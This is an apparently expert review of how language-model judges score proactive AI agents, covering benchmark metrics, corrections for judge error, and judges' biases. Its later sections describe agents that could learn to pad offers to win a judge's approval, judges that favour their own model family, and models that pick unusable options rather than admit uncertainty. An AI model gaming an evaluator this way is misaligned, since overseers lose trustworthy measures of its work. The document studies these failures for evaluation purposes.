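Measured agreement also depends on how researchers select the sample. Harfi and colleagues chose similar numbers of passes, partials and fails, but in ordinary use the mix can be very uneven. GPT-5.4 failed 82% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies after a finished task. If the judge's verdicts had that mix and people agreed with each kind of verdict as often as in the 45-reply sample, weighted kappa would drop from 0.59 to 0.38 without any change in how the judge treats a given reply. The real figure for these replies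 may well be higher, since people agreed with GPT-5.4 most on replies after a finished task.

Measured agreement also depends on which human label is used. GPT-5.4's weighted kappa is 0.59 against the majority label but 0.50 against individual ratings. Xu and colleagues compared their judge with individual annotators, so their figure would probably be a little higher against a majority label.

It is better to compare each judge with a person doing the same task. By that standard, GPT-5-mini does well at recognising a known answer, and GPT-5.4 does worse than a person, except perhaps after a task is finished. There is no published human figure to compare with *PRISM*'s panel, and the result for Lu and colleagues' reward model depends on what their annotators' 91.67% means.

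### When training a judge is worth it

Lu and colleagues' own results strongly support training a reward model, because theirs did far better than any prompted model they tested. But those prompted models all date from 2024, and a current one might do much better. *PRISM* uses the same benchmark and could have tested the released reward model on its 229 events, but it reports no such comparison.

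Newer models may not be the main reason that *PRISM*'s panel did so well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also from 2024, and GPT-4o was no better than chance on Lu and colleagues' test. The other two panel members may have outvoted GPT-4o, and *PRISM*'s question may have been easier for it. Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4o a response and asked whether to accept it. *PRISM*'s panel judges separately whether the user needs help, which may make its members less likely to accept whatever the agent did. Accepting too often also causes fewer errors if most of the correct labels are positive.

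Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking GPT-4o *PRISM*'s questions about Lu and colleagues' 120 test entries. They could also test the full panel, the reward model and a current model on the same entries. If GPT-4o alone did well, the wording of the questions would explain most of the improvement, and other teams could reuse it.

The 120 entries would reveal only large differences in accuracy, though. If a current model were right on 8 entries that the reward model got wrong, and wrong on 4 that the reward model got right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 39% of the time between two equally accurate models. Lu and colleagues have also published the test file, so recent models may have seen the answers in training. Labeling enough new entries would avoid both problems, and these entries could include the wrong proposals that the original test seems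 to lack.

If a team pays $1.30 per human vote, as Harfi and colleagues did, three votes on each of 1,760 entries, the size of Lu and colleagues' data set, would cost roughly $6,900. Training the small model adds little to that. At 3 to 5 cents per verdict, the same money buys 140,000 to 230,000 verdicts from a hosted model, or a third as many from a panel of three. The actual break-even point could be quite different, because annotators read a short log faster than a long conversation, and a prompted judge also needs some human labels for testing.

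A team comparing ten agents on a few hundred events needs only a few thousand verdicts, so it should prompt a model. A team training an agent on the verdicts could reach the break-even point quickly. If the agent makes eight proposals at each of 5,000 moments and goes through the moments five times, training takes 200,000 verdicts.

A small trained judge can run on the user's own machine, so activity logs, which can contain passwords, private messages and company documents, don't have to leave it. The judge's standard also stays the same as long as the team keeps the model file, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. If the assistant serves a group with unusual preferences, such as programmers who hate interruptions, labels from that group may teach the judge those preferences better than a written description would.

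A team with a few hundred labels from its own users can try to improve a prompted judge before deciding whether to train its own. It can use some of the labels to improve the prompt, for example by adding labelled examples or by having the judge decide whether the user needs help before it is given the response. It can then test the judge on the remaining labels, with separate results for cases where the model stayed silent and cases where it offered help. If the judge still makes the same kind of error, such as accepting silence when users wanted help, the team will know which cases to label more of before training its own.

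## Scoring agents with the judge

A team that trusts its judge can score an agent by running it on recorded events and counting the judge's verdicts. Lu and colleagues scored eight models this way on ProactiveBench's test set, which has 233 events from real computer use in 12 scenarios. The models date from 2024, so their ranking is mostly outdated, but papers from 2026 still use the benchmark and its metrics.

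### From an agent's output to a score

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user types "list.swift" in a code editor. The agent receives this event and the earlier ones, with instructions to offer help only when necessary. It returns the purpose of the user's last action, its thoughts, a proposed task (or "null" for silence) and a message to the user. The judge reads the log and the proposal and accepts or rejects it. In this example, GPT-4o was the agent and offered tips on managing files in the editor, or help with the file's content. Lu and colleagues consider the offer irrelevant because the user had only just created the file.

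Each event adds one to the count of accepted offers, rejected offers, correct silences or missed needs. Precision is the share of offers that the judge accepts. Recall is accepted offers divided by accepted offers plus missed needs. Accuracy is the share of all events on which the judge accepts the agent's choice, whether it spoke or not. The headline score is

F1 = 2 × accepted offers / (2 × accepted offers + rejected offers + missed needs).

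GPT-4o's published percentages fit 104 accepted offers, 112 rejected offers, 9 correct silences and 2 missed needs, which give an F1 of 208 / 322 = 64.60%. Replacing one rejected offer with one that the judge accepts would raise the F1 to 65.02%. Replacing it with a correct silence would raise the F1 to 64.80%, and replacing it with a missed need would leave the F1 unchanged.

The counts in this table are reconstructed in the same way, but Lu and colleagues reported the percentages themselves. The two models named "Proactive" are the ones they trained for the task.

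| Agent | Accepted offers | Rejected offers | Correct silences | Missed needs | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 111 | 112 | 4 | 0 | 49.78% | 50.66% | 66.47% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Proactive | 105 | 106 | 15 | 1 | 49.76% | 52.86% | 66.25% |
| GPT-4o | 104 | 112 | 9 | 2 | 48.15% | 49.78% | 64.60% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 93 | 112 | 20 | 2 | 45.37% | 49.78% | 62.00% |
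| Qwen2-7B | 99 | 126 | 0 | 2 | 44.00% | 43.61% | 60.74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87 | 141 | 4 | 1 | 38.16% | 39.06% | 55.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 145 | 3 | 0 | 35.28% | 36.12% | 52.15% |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 25 | 42 | 94 | 66 | 37.31% | 52.42% | 31.65% |

The LLaMA-3.1-8B row adds up to 233 events, while the other seven rows fit 227. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but six events are too few to change the results much.

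### An agent that always speaks

An agent that never misses a need has a recall of 100%. Its F1 then depends only on p, the share of its offers that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Qwen2-7B-Proactive has the best F1 score in the table, 66.47%, with 100% recall and 49.78% precision. It offered help at 223 of 227 events, and the judge rejected about half of those offers.

An agent that always speaks gets perfect recall because it has no silences for the judge to reject. If it offers the programmer help with her bookmarks when she needs help with OAuth, the formula counts a rejected offer but no missed need. The number of needs in the recall formula therefore varies with the agent. It is 79 for GPT-4o-mini and 111 for Qwen2-7B-Proactive, although the users were the same.

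Claude-3-Sonnet spoke at only 67 events. It ranks last by F1 but second by accuracy, because its 94 correct silences count towards accuracy and not towards F1. If it had spoken at every event and the judge had accepted the same share of its offers, its F1 would have risen to 54% and its accuracy would have fallen to 37%. Lu and colleagues define the agent's goal as maximizing the average of R, which equals accuracy, but they use F1 as their headline score.

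The published false-alarm figure is one minus precision, so it measures the share of an agent's offers that the judge rejected, not how often the agent interrupts people who need nothing. Claude-3-Sonnet has a higher figure than Qwen2-7B-Proactive (62.69% against 50.22%), although it made fewer rejected offers (42 against 112). Dividing rejected offers by rejected offers plus correct silences gives 31% for Claude and 97% for Qwen. This only approximates how often each agent interrupts when no help is needed, because the rejected offers may include wrong proposals to people who did need help.

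Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* that the benchmark's annotations mark silence as acceptable at about 51% of test events. An agent that never spoke would therefore be about as accurate as the best agent in the table, so accuracy is also an imperfect measure.

A score that penalizes rejected offers is more informative. Suppose an accepted offer scores 1, a rejected one scores −c, and silence scores 0. Qwen2-7B-Proactive's total is then 111 − 112c and Claude-3-Sonnet's is 25 − 42c. Claude overtakes Qwen once c passes about 1.23, but by then both totals are negative and the user would be better off without either agent. Claude's low rank is therefore fair because the judge rejected most of its offers, not because it made few. Even the best agents in the table are better than silence only if c is below a threshold slightly under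 1.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show that F1 penalises constant offers only lightly. The researchers trained a small controller that decides when a language model should make an offer and lists the files, searches and programs the offer should concern. They tested it with 14 language models, using Lu and colleagues' released reward model as the judge. When the models decided for themselves whether to speak, their average F1 was 61.3%. When the researchers called on them at every event and supplied the controller's list, the average was 70.7%, and all 14 models improved. When the controller also chose the moments, the average rose to 74.0%.

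The first of these improvements combines more frequent offers with better context and a different prompt, so it doesn't prove that talking more helps. The second comes from timing alone, which added only 3.2 points. For GPT-5.4, timing added 2.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.9 between repeated runs of the full system.

Agents with nearly the same F1 can also behave very differently. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of giving an agent memory. With the language model GLM-4.7, their F1 scores on ProactiveBench are 69.64% and 69.57%, but the first agent misses 8.5% of needs and the second misses 28.7%. If the miss rate is one minus recall, about 56% of the first agent's offers were accepted and 68% of the second's, so someone who hates interruptions might well prefer the second.

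### Three proposals, one acceptance

Lu and colleagues also let agents offer up to three proposals at once. The judge checks them one by one, and the agent succeeds if the judge accepts any of them. GPT-4o-mini's F1 rises from 52.15% to 78.80%, GPT-4o's from 64.60% to 77.72%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's from 55.06% to 69.10%.

Extra attempts can explain this even if the offers were no better. The judge accepted 35% of GPT-4o-mini's single offers. At that rate, three independent attempts would include at least one accepted offer 73% of the time. The actual figure was 65%, probably because offers for the same event resemble each other and because at some moments the judge would reject any offer.

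The score doesn't penalize the extra reading. GPT-4o-mini made proposals at 222 events in this setting, so if it used all three proposals each time, a user would have had 666 to read. LLaMA-3.1-8B had a recall of 100% and identical precision and accuracy (52.79%), so it must have made a proposal at every event. It still scored higher than the best agent limited to one proposal.

More proposals also give the judge more chances to wrongly accept one. Based on its test results, the judge could wrongly accept as many as 11% of unneeded proposals. At that rate, if its errors are independent, it would accept at least one of three unneeded proposals 30% of the time.

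A short menu may still be a good design, since a programmer can skip two irrelevant lines quickly. But the score of an agent that offers a menu shouldn't be compared with that of an agent that has to choose one offer. A team could report how many proposals the user sees for each one accepted, or have the agent rank its proposals and score only the first.

### When most silences are correct

When users need help less often, a larger share of the silences the judge rejects are correct, and users may need help far less often in ordinary use than in the judge's test. Suppose an agent stays silent at 1,000 moments and the user needed help at 50 of them. At the error rates from its test, the judge would reject 40 of the 50 mistaken silences (80%) and about 127 of the 950 correct ones (13.3%). A developer who reviewed these 167 rejected silences for missed opportunities would find that the agent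 was right to stay silent in about three-quarters of them.

The judge also overstates the overall rate of missed needs, flagging them at 16.7% of silent moments when the true rate is 5%. It would flag 13.3% even for an agent that missed nothing. These errors make agents look more alike. If a second agent missed needs at 10% of its silent moments, the judge would flag 20%, so a real difference of 5 points would shrink to 3.3.

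### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, a team can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Let θ be the true share of silences that are missed needs and x the share that the judge rejects. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of missed needs that the judge rejects, here 24 / 30 = 0.800. Specificity, q₀, is the share of correct silences that it accepts, here 26 / 30 = 0.867. The judge's rejections are a mixture of caught needs and wrongly rejected silences:

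x = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (x + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With x = 0.167, this is 0.033 / 0.667 = 0.05, the true rate in the example.

The answer is less precise than it looks because each of the two error rates comes from only 30 silences. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the evaluated cases. In the example, the interval runs from 0 to about 19%. Having the judge score a million more silences would hardly narrow it. With ten times as many human-labelled silences and the same error rates, it would run from 0 to 11%.

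Lee and colleagues also give a rule for choosing which labels to collect. In this example, the rule gives a ratio of about four correct silences to every missed need, because correct silences are so common that a small error in specificity matters most.

In a simulation, the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, with 1,000 cases to score and 200 human labels. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

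The correction also works when help is needed more often in the labelled set than in the evaluated one, as it is here because the judge's test set was deliberately balanced. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the observed rate. People marked 50% of the test silences as missed needs and the judge marked 46.7%, so this method would add 3.3 points to the observed 16.7%. The resulting 20% is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

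Sometimes a team should skip the judge and use its human labels directly. If people labelled 60 randomly chosen silences from this agent and found 3 missed needs, the interval would be about 2% to 14%, which is narrower than the interval from 1,000 judge verdicts corrected with 60 labels. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that both must exceed about 85% for the judge to have any advantage, and about 96% when the true rate is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the requirement. With a judge, though, a team can reuse the labels for the next agent, whereas labelling each agent's silences directly means paying people every time.

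### Where the correction fails

The formula can give impossible answers. If the judge rejected 10% of an agent's silences, the corrected rate would be −5%, because the judge would be expected to reject 13.3% even if the agent had missed no needs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers are similar, sets such results to zero. A proactive agent whose rate was set to zero this way could still have missed needs that the test couldn't detect.

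Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 also magnifies errors in the inputs. For the reward model on silences, the divisor is 0.667, which makes errors 1.5 times as large. In Lu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was a far worse judge. Its divisor over all 120 responses was 1/60, so the correction would multiply errors by 60.

The most doubtful assumption is that the judge has the same error rates for every agent. A cautious agent may stay silent at harder moments than a talkative one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when error rates differ between models, using one set of labels to correct them all can create false differences. Suppose two agents both miss needs at 5% of their silent moments, but the judge's specificity is 86.7% on the first agent's silences and 80% on the second's. The judge reports miss rates of 16.7% and 23%. Correcting both with the first agent's error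 rates gives 5% and 14.5%, which widens the false gap from 6.3 to 9.5 percentage points. A team should check the judge on some silences from each agent it compares.

Lu and colleagues' table gives no confidence intervals. If we count only the uncertainty from the sample of 223 offers, Qwen2-7B-Proactive's precision could plausibly be from 43% to 56%, giving an F1 of 60% to 72%. GPT-4o's F1 of 64.60% is well inside that range. If the judge accepted all good offers and 11% of bad ones, Qwen's true precision would be about 44% and its F1 about 61%.

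The real uncertainty is larger because events from the same scenario are related. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. It redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each resample and repeats the correction 10,000 times. A team using ProactiveBench could resample scenarios the same way, though 12 scenarios would give only a rough interval.

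### Why the judge must stay fixed

*PRISM*'s main claim is an F1 of 86.61% on ProactiveBench, 20.14 points above Qwen2-7B-Proactive's 66.47%. But a panel of prompted models judged *PRISM*, while Lu and colleagues' reward model judged Qwen2-7B-Proactive.

Five rows of *PRISM*'s results table match Lu and colleagues' table in all 25 percentages. Both tables have the same rounding error for GPT-4o-mini, whose precision of 35.28% and false-alarm figure of 64.73% add up to 100.01%. *PRISM* labels these rows as verdicts from the language-model judge and describes one evaluation procedure for all systems. A new judge would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure, so *PRISM* almost certainly copied the rows.

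The appendix rescores only DeepSeek-R1 and *PRISM*'s own agent. The only gains that *PRISM* measured with one judge are therefore 3.3 points over DeepSeek-R1 and 13.3 over Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers trained to make their agent. Both are worthwhile improvements, but neither shows how far the agent is ahead of Qwen2-7B-Proactive.

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, with Lu and colleagues' reward model as the judge, and got very different results.

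| Agent | Judge | Source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | Reward model | Lu and colleagues | 49.8% | 100% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | Liu and colleagues | 15% | 99% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B with controller | Reward model | Liu and colleagues | 57% | 97% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Panel of models | *PRISM* | 73.3% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Panel of models | *PRISM* | 72.4% | 98.1% | 83.3% |
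| *PRISM*'s agent | Panel of models | *PRISM* | 77.1% | 98.9% | 86.6% |

Qwen3-8B's F1 is 26% in one study and 73% in the other. The judge may account for much of the difference, but the agent's prompt also matters. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to propose one short, concrete task, its F1 rose to 55% with the same reward model.

Another sign that *PRISM*'s panel is more generous comes from a faster version of its agent, without the slow reasoning step. This version had a recall of 100%, a precision of 71.08% and an accuracy of 71.07%, which fit an agent that almost never stayed silent. Its F1 was 83.09%, while Qwen2-7B-Proactive, which also spoke nearly all the time, scored 66.47% with the reward model. *PRISM*'s offers may instead be better, as the people who evaluated its full agent accepted 74% of them. But those people didn't evaluate any of Lu and colleagues' agents, so they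 may have been more generous too.

To separate the effects, someone could run *PRISM*'s agent and Qwen2-7B-Proactive on the same events and score both agents with both judges. If *PRISM*'s agent led by about 20 points with each judge, the published comparison would be valid. If the lead shrank to a few points, most of the gain would have come from the change of judge.

A second problem with *PRISM*'s judge is that DeepSeek-R1 votes on the panel and is also one of the agents the panel scores. It could favour its own offers and those of *PRISM*'s agent, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Harfi and colleagues list this kind of self-preference among the known faults of language-model judges, and guarded against it by rescoring ProactBench with judges from other model families.

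In *PRISM*, including DeepSeek-R1 on the judging panel seems to have had little effect on the scores. A panel without it gave DeepSeek-R1 an F1 of 82.92% instead of 83.28%, and *PRISM*'s agent 86.05% instead of 86.61%. Human raters gave them 82.05% and 84.85%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1's vote therefore can't explain much of the 20-point gain, though the switch from a reward model to a panel could.

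Keeping a judge fixed means keeping its model, prompt and treatment of silence the same. A team that has to change any of these should save every agent's proposals and rescore them all with the new judge. Harfi and colleagues' judge cost 5 cents or less per verdict, so at that price rescoring eight agents on 233 events (1,864 verdicts) would cost less than $100.

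## When the judge rewards surface features

A judge can agree with people on most of a test set even if it bases its verdicts on surface features instead of usefulness. Good offers of help tend to share features such as length or a confident tone, so a judge that has learned to reward one of these will usually reach the same verdict as people. It will misjudge useless offers that have the feature and useful offers that lack it.

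### How length can stand in for usefulness

Suppose a team has labels for these eight offers, all invented.

| Offer | Words | Relevant to the user's work | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the OAuth tutorials | 31 | Yes | Accept |
| Code sample for the payment page | 38 | Yes | Accept |
| Comparison of three remote-working programs | 27 | Yes | Accept |
| Correction of a misspelt variable | 9 | Yes | Accept |
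| Help tidying bookmarks | 8 | No | Reject |
| Productivity tips | 11 | No | Reject |
| List of advanced topics | 14 | No | Reject |
| Weather forecast | 7 | No | Reject |

A judge that accepts offers of more than 20 words and rejects the rest agrees with people on seven of the eight offers (a kappa of 0.75). This is partly because useful offers have to name details such as the tutorials or the payment page, which makes them longer. But the judge would also accept the bookmark offer if it were padded to 30 words, and reject the OAuth summary if it were cut to ten. Testing on more offers from the same source probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because the longer offers would tend to be the useful ones there too.

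When usefulness is hard to read, the most accurate prediction even gives length some weight. Let ρ be the correlation between length and usefulness, and suppose the judge has only a noisy reading of usefulness, with reliability λ (1 is a perfect reading, 0 is pure noise). If the noise has nothing to do with length and usefulness and length both have a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of usefulness gives length the weight

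b = ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

With ρ = 0.5, the weight on length is 0.06 when λ is 0.9 and 0.29 when λ is 0.5. A judge of proactiveness has to infer what someone wants from a log of clicks, so its estimate of an offer's quality is probably poor, and it gains more from relying on length than a judge that checks arithmetic. Its predictions stay accurate only as long as longer offers are better, and an agent trained on its judgments can learn to make offers longer without improving them.

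### Features that could mislead a judge of proactiveness

| Feature | Why it goes with good help | Evidence that judges reward it |
|---|---|---|
| The presence of an offer | An agent usually has to speak to help | Yes, in a judge without training for the task |
| A generic closing offer | Polite, helpful replies often end with one | None yet, though models often write them |
| Length | Specific help takes words | Yes, in general reward models, but some newer ones penalise length |
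| Confident tone | Correct answers often sound sure | Yes, in general reward models |
| Repetition of finished work | It is accurate and on topic | None yet, though models often do it |
| Likeness to the judge's own style | The judge may find familiar replies better | Yes, in ProactBench, though other explanations remain |

In Lu and colleagues' test, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every offer, wanted or not, and rejected most silences. Training on human labels removed this bias toward offers, at least on entries like those in the test.

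### Length, lists and flattery in general reward models

Most measurements of how surface features affect judges use answers to questions, not offers of help. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with those of four reward models and three prompted judges. Across all features, the models disagreed with people on an average of 39.4% of pairs.

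The reward models disagreed with people on jargon and vagueness more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Vagueness matters a lot for proactive agents, because an offer to "help with your project" fits almost any log.

The prompted judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it about as often as people did but still disagreed with them on many individual pairs, so a similar overall rate does not mean that a judge agrees with people.

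Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the data behind the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. The pairs differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but we should expect this kind of exaggeration. If two answers have the same substance and annotators choose the list 65% of the time, a judge would match them most often by choosing the list every time.

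Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Correct answers averaged 171 words, incorrect ones 184, and padded versions of the correct ones 477. An older model did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, probably because their developers had selected training data to discourage long-windedness. A team therefore can't assume that its judge favours long offers and has to measure the direction of the bias.

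The same reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A proactive agent often has good reason to hedge, because it is guessing what the user wants. A judge of proactiveness with this bias will score "You need a comparison of these three programs" above "Would a comparison of these programs help?", although the question is easier for a busy user to turn down.

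### Two judges of the same websites

Judges that agree with people about equally often can still encourage very different amounts of text. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* by Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), users asked two anonymous models to build the same website and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained reward models on 20,160 of these votes. One version read the websites' code, and another saw only a recording of a program clicking and typing through each finished site. On later votes, the version that read code agreed with users 69.7% of the time, and the best version without code agreed 69.0% of the time.

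Chi and colleagues used each kind of judge to train a model that writes websites. The model trained with the judge that saw no code wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained with the judge that read code, and 88.5% of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other model. Earlier work they cite found a preference for length in reward models that read only code. They don't measure this preference in their own judges, so their result is only indirect evidence of it. For training, they used recordings with random clicks, which are easier to produce but lowered the agreement of the judge without code below 69.0%. The gap between the two judges was therefore wider in training than in the headline figures.

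A judge that sees only a website in use, and not its code, can't reward code length directly. Similarly, a judge of proactiveness could look at the help itself, such as the finished summary of the OAuth results, instead of a sentence offering it. The wording of the offer would then matter less, but producing the help for every offer would take more work.

### Closing remarks and repeated work

When a user has finished a task, a model can easily reply politely without helping. Harfi and colleagues sorted the 1,079 failed replies that eight models gave at this stage of ProactBench. In 45%, the model repeated or reformatted the finished work, and in 44% it closed with pleasantries such as wishing the user a great hike. Another 6% were bare acknowledgements like "Sounds good. Good luck." The remaining failures were mostly suggestions unrelated to anything the user had said, such as buying travel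 insurance.

GPT-5.4 sorted the failures into categories using the judge's explanation of each one and the words the judge had quoted. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted 199 of them again and chose the same category for 87.4% (a kappa of 0.78). If Claude Opus 4.7 worked from the same explanations, this agreement doesn't show that a person reading the full replies would sort them the same way.

Generic closings made up 70% of GPT-4o's failures but only 20% of GPT-5.5's. Most of GPT-5.5's failures (69%) repeated finished work. A judge that rewarded either kind of failure would therefore change the ranking as well as the scores. With half marks for partial credit, GPT-5.5 scores 50.0% at this stage and GPT-4o scores 13.9%. If the judge gave full marks to every generic closing, GPT-4o would score about 71% and GPT-5.5 about 57%. If it gave full marks for repetition instead, Qwen2.5-7B would rise from 15.4%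 to about 78%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 76%.

Under ProactBench's marking scheme, generic offers always fail. To pass after a finished task, a reply must add something useful for the future and connect it to a specific detail from earlier in the conversation. A restated summary fails because it adds nothing, and advice to check the weather fails because it has no connection to what the user said. The judge also gets no description of the simulated user's personality or communication style, which makes it less likely to reward a reply for matching them, though it could still infer the style from the user's messages.

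The scheme does less to prevent long replies from scoring well. In a version of the hatchback example, GPT-5.5 passed with an eleven-point packing checklist. A reply with eleven suggestions has eleven chances to include one that meets the criteria, and the general rules don't penalize the other ten. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of models trained against rubrics that gave 90.2% of the weight to criteria for including something. Replies met more of these criteria as they got longer, but length didn't help them meet criteria for leaving something out.

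ProactBench's published token counts allow a rough check of whether its judge favors longer replies. Across the ten models with figures, the rank correlation between tokens generated and overall score is about 0.5, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. The counts probably include hidden reasoning for some models, and better models may write more because they include more useful content. Testing the judge itself would require cutting passing replies down to their one useful suggestion and having GPT-5.4 mark them again.

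### GPT-5.5's lead under three judges

GPT-5.4 writes ProactBench's marking schemes and applies them, and the top-scoring model, GPT-5.5, comes from the same company. To check for self-preference, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 mark the same replies from seven models in 50 of the conversations. The scores below are for replies after a finished task, and the runner-up's scores are calculated from the published leads.

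| | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9% | 35.7% | 33.7% |
| Runner-up | 27.4% | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| Lead in points | 25.5 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5 stays first under all three judges, but its lead shrinks by two thirds under Claude and by four fifths under Kimi. These two judges give GPT-5.5 lower scores, while the runner-up's score hardly changes, so they don't seem to be stricter with every model.

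Scores for all stages of the conversation show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each scored highest under the judge from their own family, which would happen by chance one time in 27. The four models unrelated to any judge averaged 55%, 55% and 57% under the three judges. After adjusting for these small differences in strictness, models score about 5 to 8 points higher under a related judge. Qwen3.5-397B also overtook GPT-5.5 for first place overall under both of the new judges.

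Self-preference is the most natural explanation, but the new judges may also have made more mistakes. GPT-5.4 wrote the marking schemes and may apply them more accurately than a model that reads them for the first time. It's also the only one of the three judges that the researchers compared with people, and its agreement with people was highest after finished tasks. At that stage, the kappa between Kimi's verdicts and GPT-5.4's was only 0.17, and between Claude's and GPT-5.4's it was 0.37. But the human comparison included just seven of GPT-5.5's replies, and GPT-5.4 matched the majority on four of them.

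The new judges used the same GPT-5.4 schemes, so changing the judge can't remove any preference built into the schemes. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tend to suggest the same next step, the scheme will favour that step whichever judge marks the replies. The lead under the new judges is also uncertain. The 50 conversations contain about 50 replies per model that follow a finished task, so the 5-point lead under Kimi amounts to two or three passes. To find out how good GPT-5.5 is, researchers could have another company's model write new schemes and have people mark GPT-5.5's replies alongside the runner-up's.

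### Proactive options that cannot work

Agents can also behave in ways that only look proactive. In the multimodal ProactiveBench, a model that can't answer a question about a picture can choose from a list that includes helpful requests, such as asking for more strokes in an unfinished sketch. De Min and colleagues replaced these with random requests from other tasks, so a model looking at a sketch might be offered "rewind the video". A model that understood why it needed help should not have chosen the random requests.

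When the proactive options couldn't work, three of the six models in the published comparison chose them 60%, 86% and 90% less often than on the original test. The other three, which had been the most proactive on the original test, kept choosing them. One of these, a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Vicuna, chose them 49% of the time, up from 37% when the options were valid. De Min and colleagues conclude that these three models were less willing to admit that they didn't know, rather than better at recognising what would help.

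A score that counted proactive choices would have ranked these models highest. The benchmark's accuracy score is harder to inflate because the model must eventually name the object correctly. But when the researchers added hints that encouraged proactive requests, in 16% of cases the models kept making requests until they ran out of turns. An agent that watches someone's computer can fail the same way by making offer after offer, and a judge that rewards the presence of an offer would give each one a good score.

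### Surface features that people value

Some surface features make help better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and that some ask for them. The right correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero. A list is also easier to skim than a paragraph, which helps a programmer who is busy with other work.

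The data on lists support this argument. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models agreed with people more on lists than on any other feature, disagreeing on only about 15% of pairs. If the models chose the list about as often as the overall rate of 89.5%, people must have chosen it in roughly three quarters of the pairs or more. Removing the models' preference for lists entirely would have made them worse judges.

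Removing reward models' preference for longer answers can do similar harm. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods for doing this lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

A judge should therefore respond to a feature about as much as people do. The choice of people matters, because surface features can sway them too. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews evidence that annotators favour long replies and replies that match the user's beliefs. A long offer takes up a user's time and may interrupt her train of thought, but it does no harm to an annotator who is paid to read it. If annotators like long offers more than users do, a judge can match the annotators perfectly and still reward offers that are too long. Annotators should at least be busy with a task of their own when the offer appears.

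### Testing a judge for surface features

Five tests can show whether a judge relies on surface features. The cut-offs in the table are suggestions, and a team should set its own before it sees any results.

| Test | What to do | The judge fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one feature | Change an offer's length or tone but not its substance | Its acceptance rate changes more than people's, beyond what chance explains |
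| Swap the offer | Insert a good offer from another moment | It accepts more than 10% of the swapped offers that people reject |
| Hide the log | Show the judge only the offer | It keeps more than half of its lead over chance |
| Replace the judge | Use another model family, with newly written criteria | The agents change places, or an agent leads only under a related judge |
| Compare the errors | Sort offers by the feature and compare the judge's verdicts with people's | Its excess or shortfall in acceptances grows with the feature |

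When a language model lengthens an offer for the editing test, it may also change the vocabulary or add a useful detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer to add the feature, rewrote the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, which both reflect the rewriting model's habits. People should check that the substance is unchanged and judge both versions themselves.

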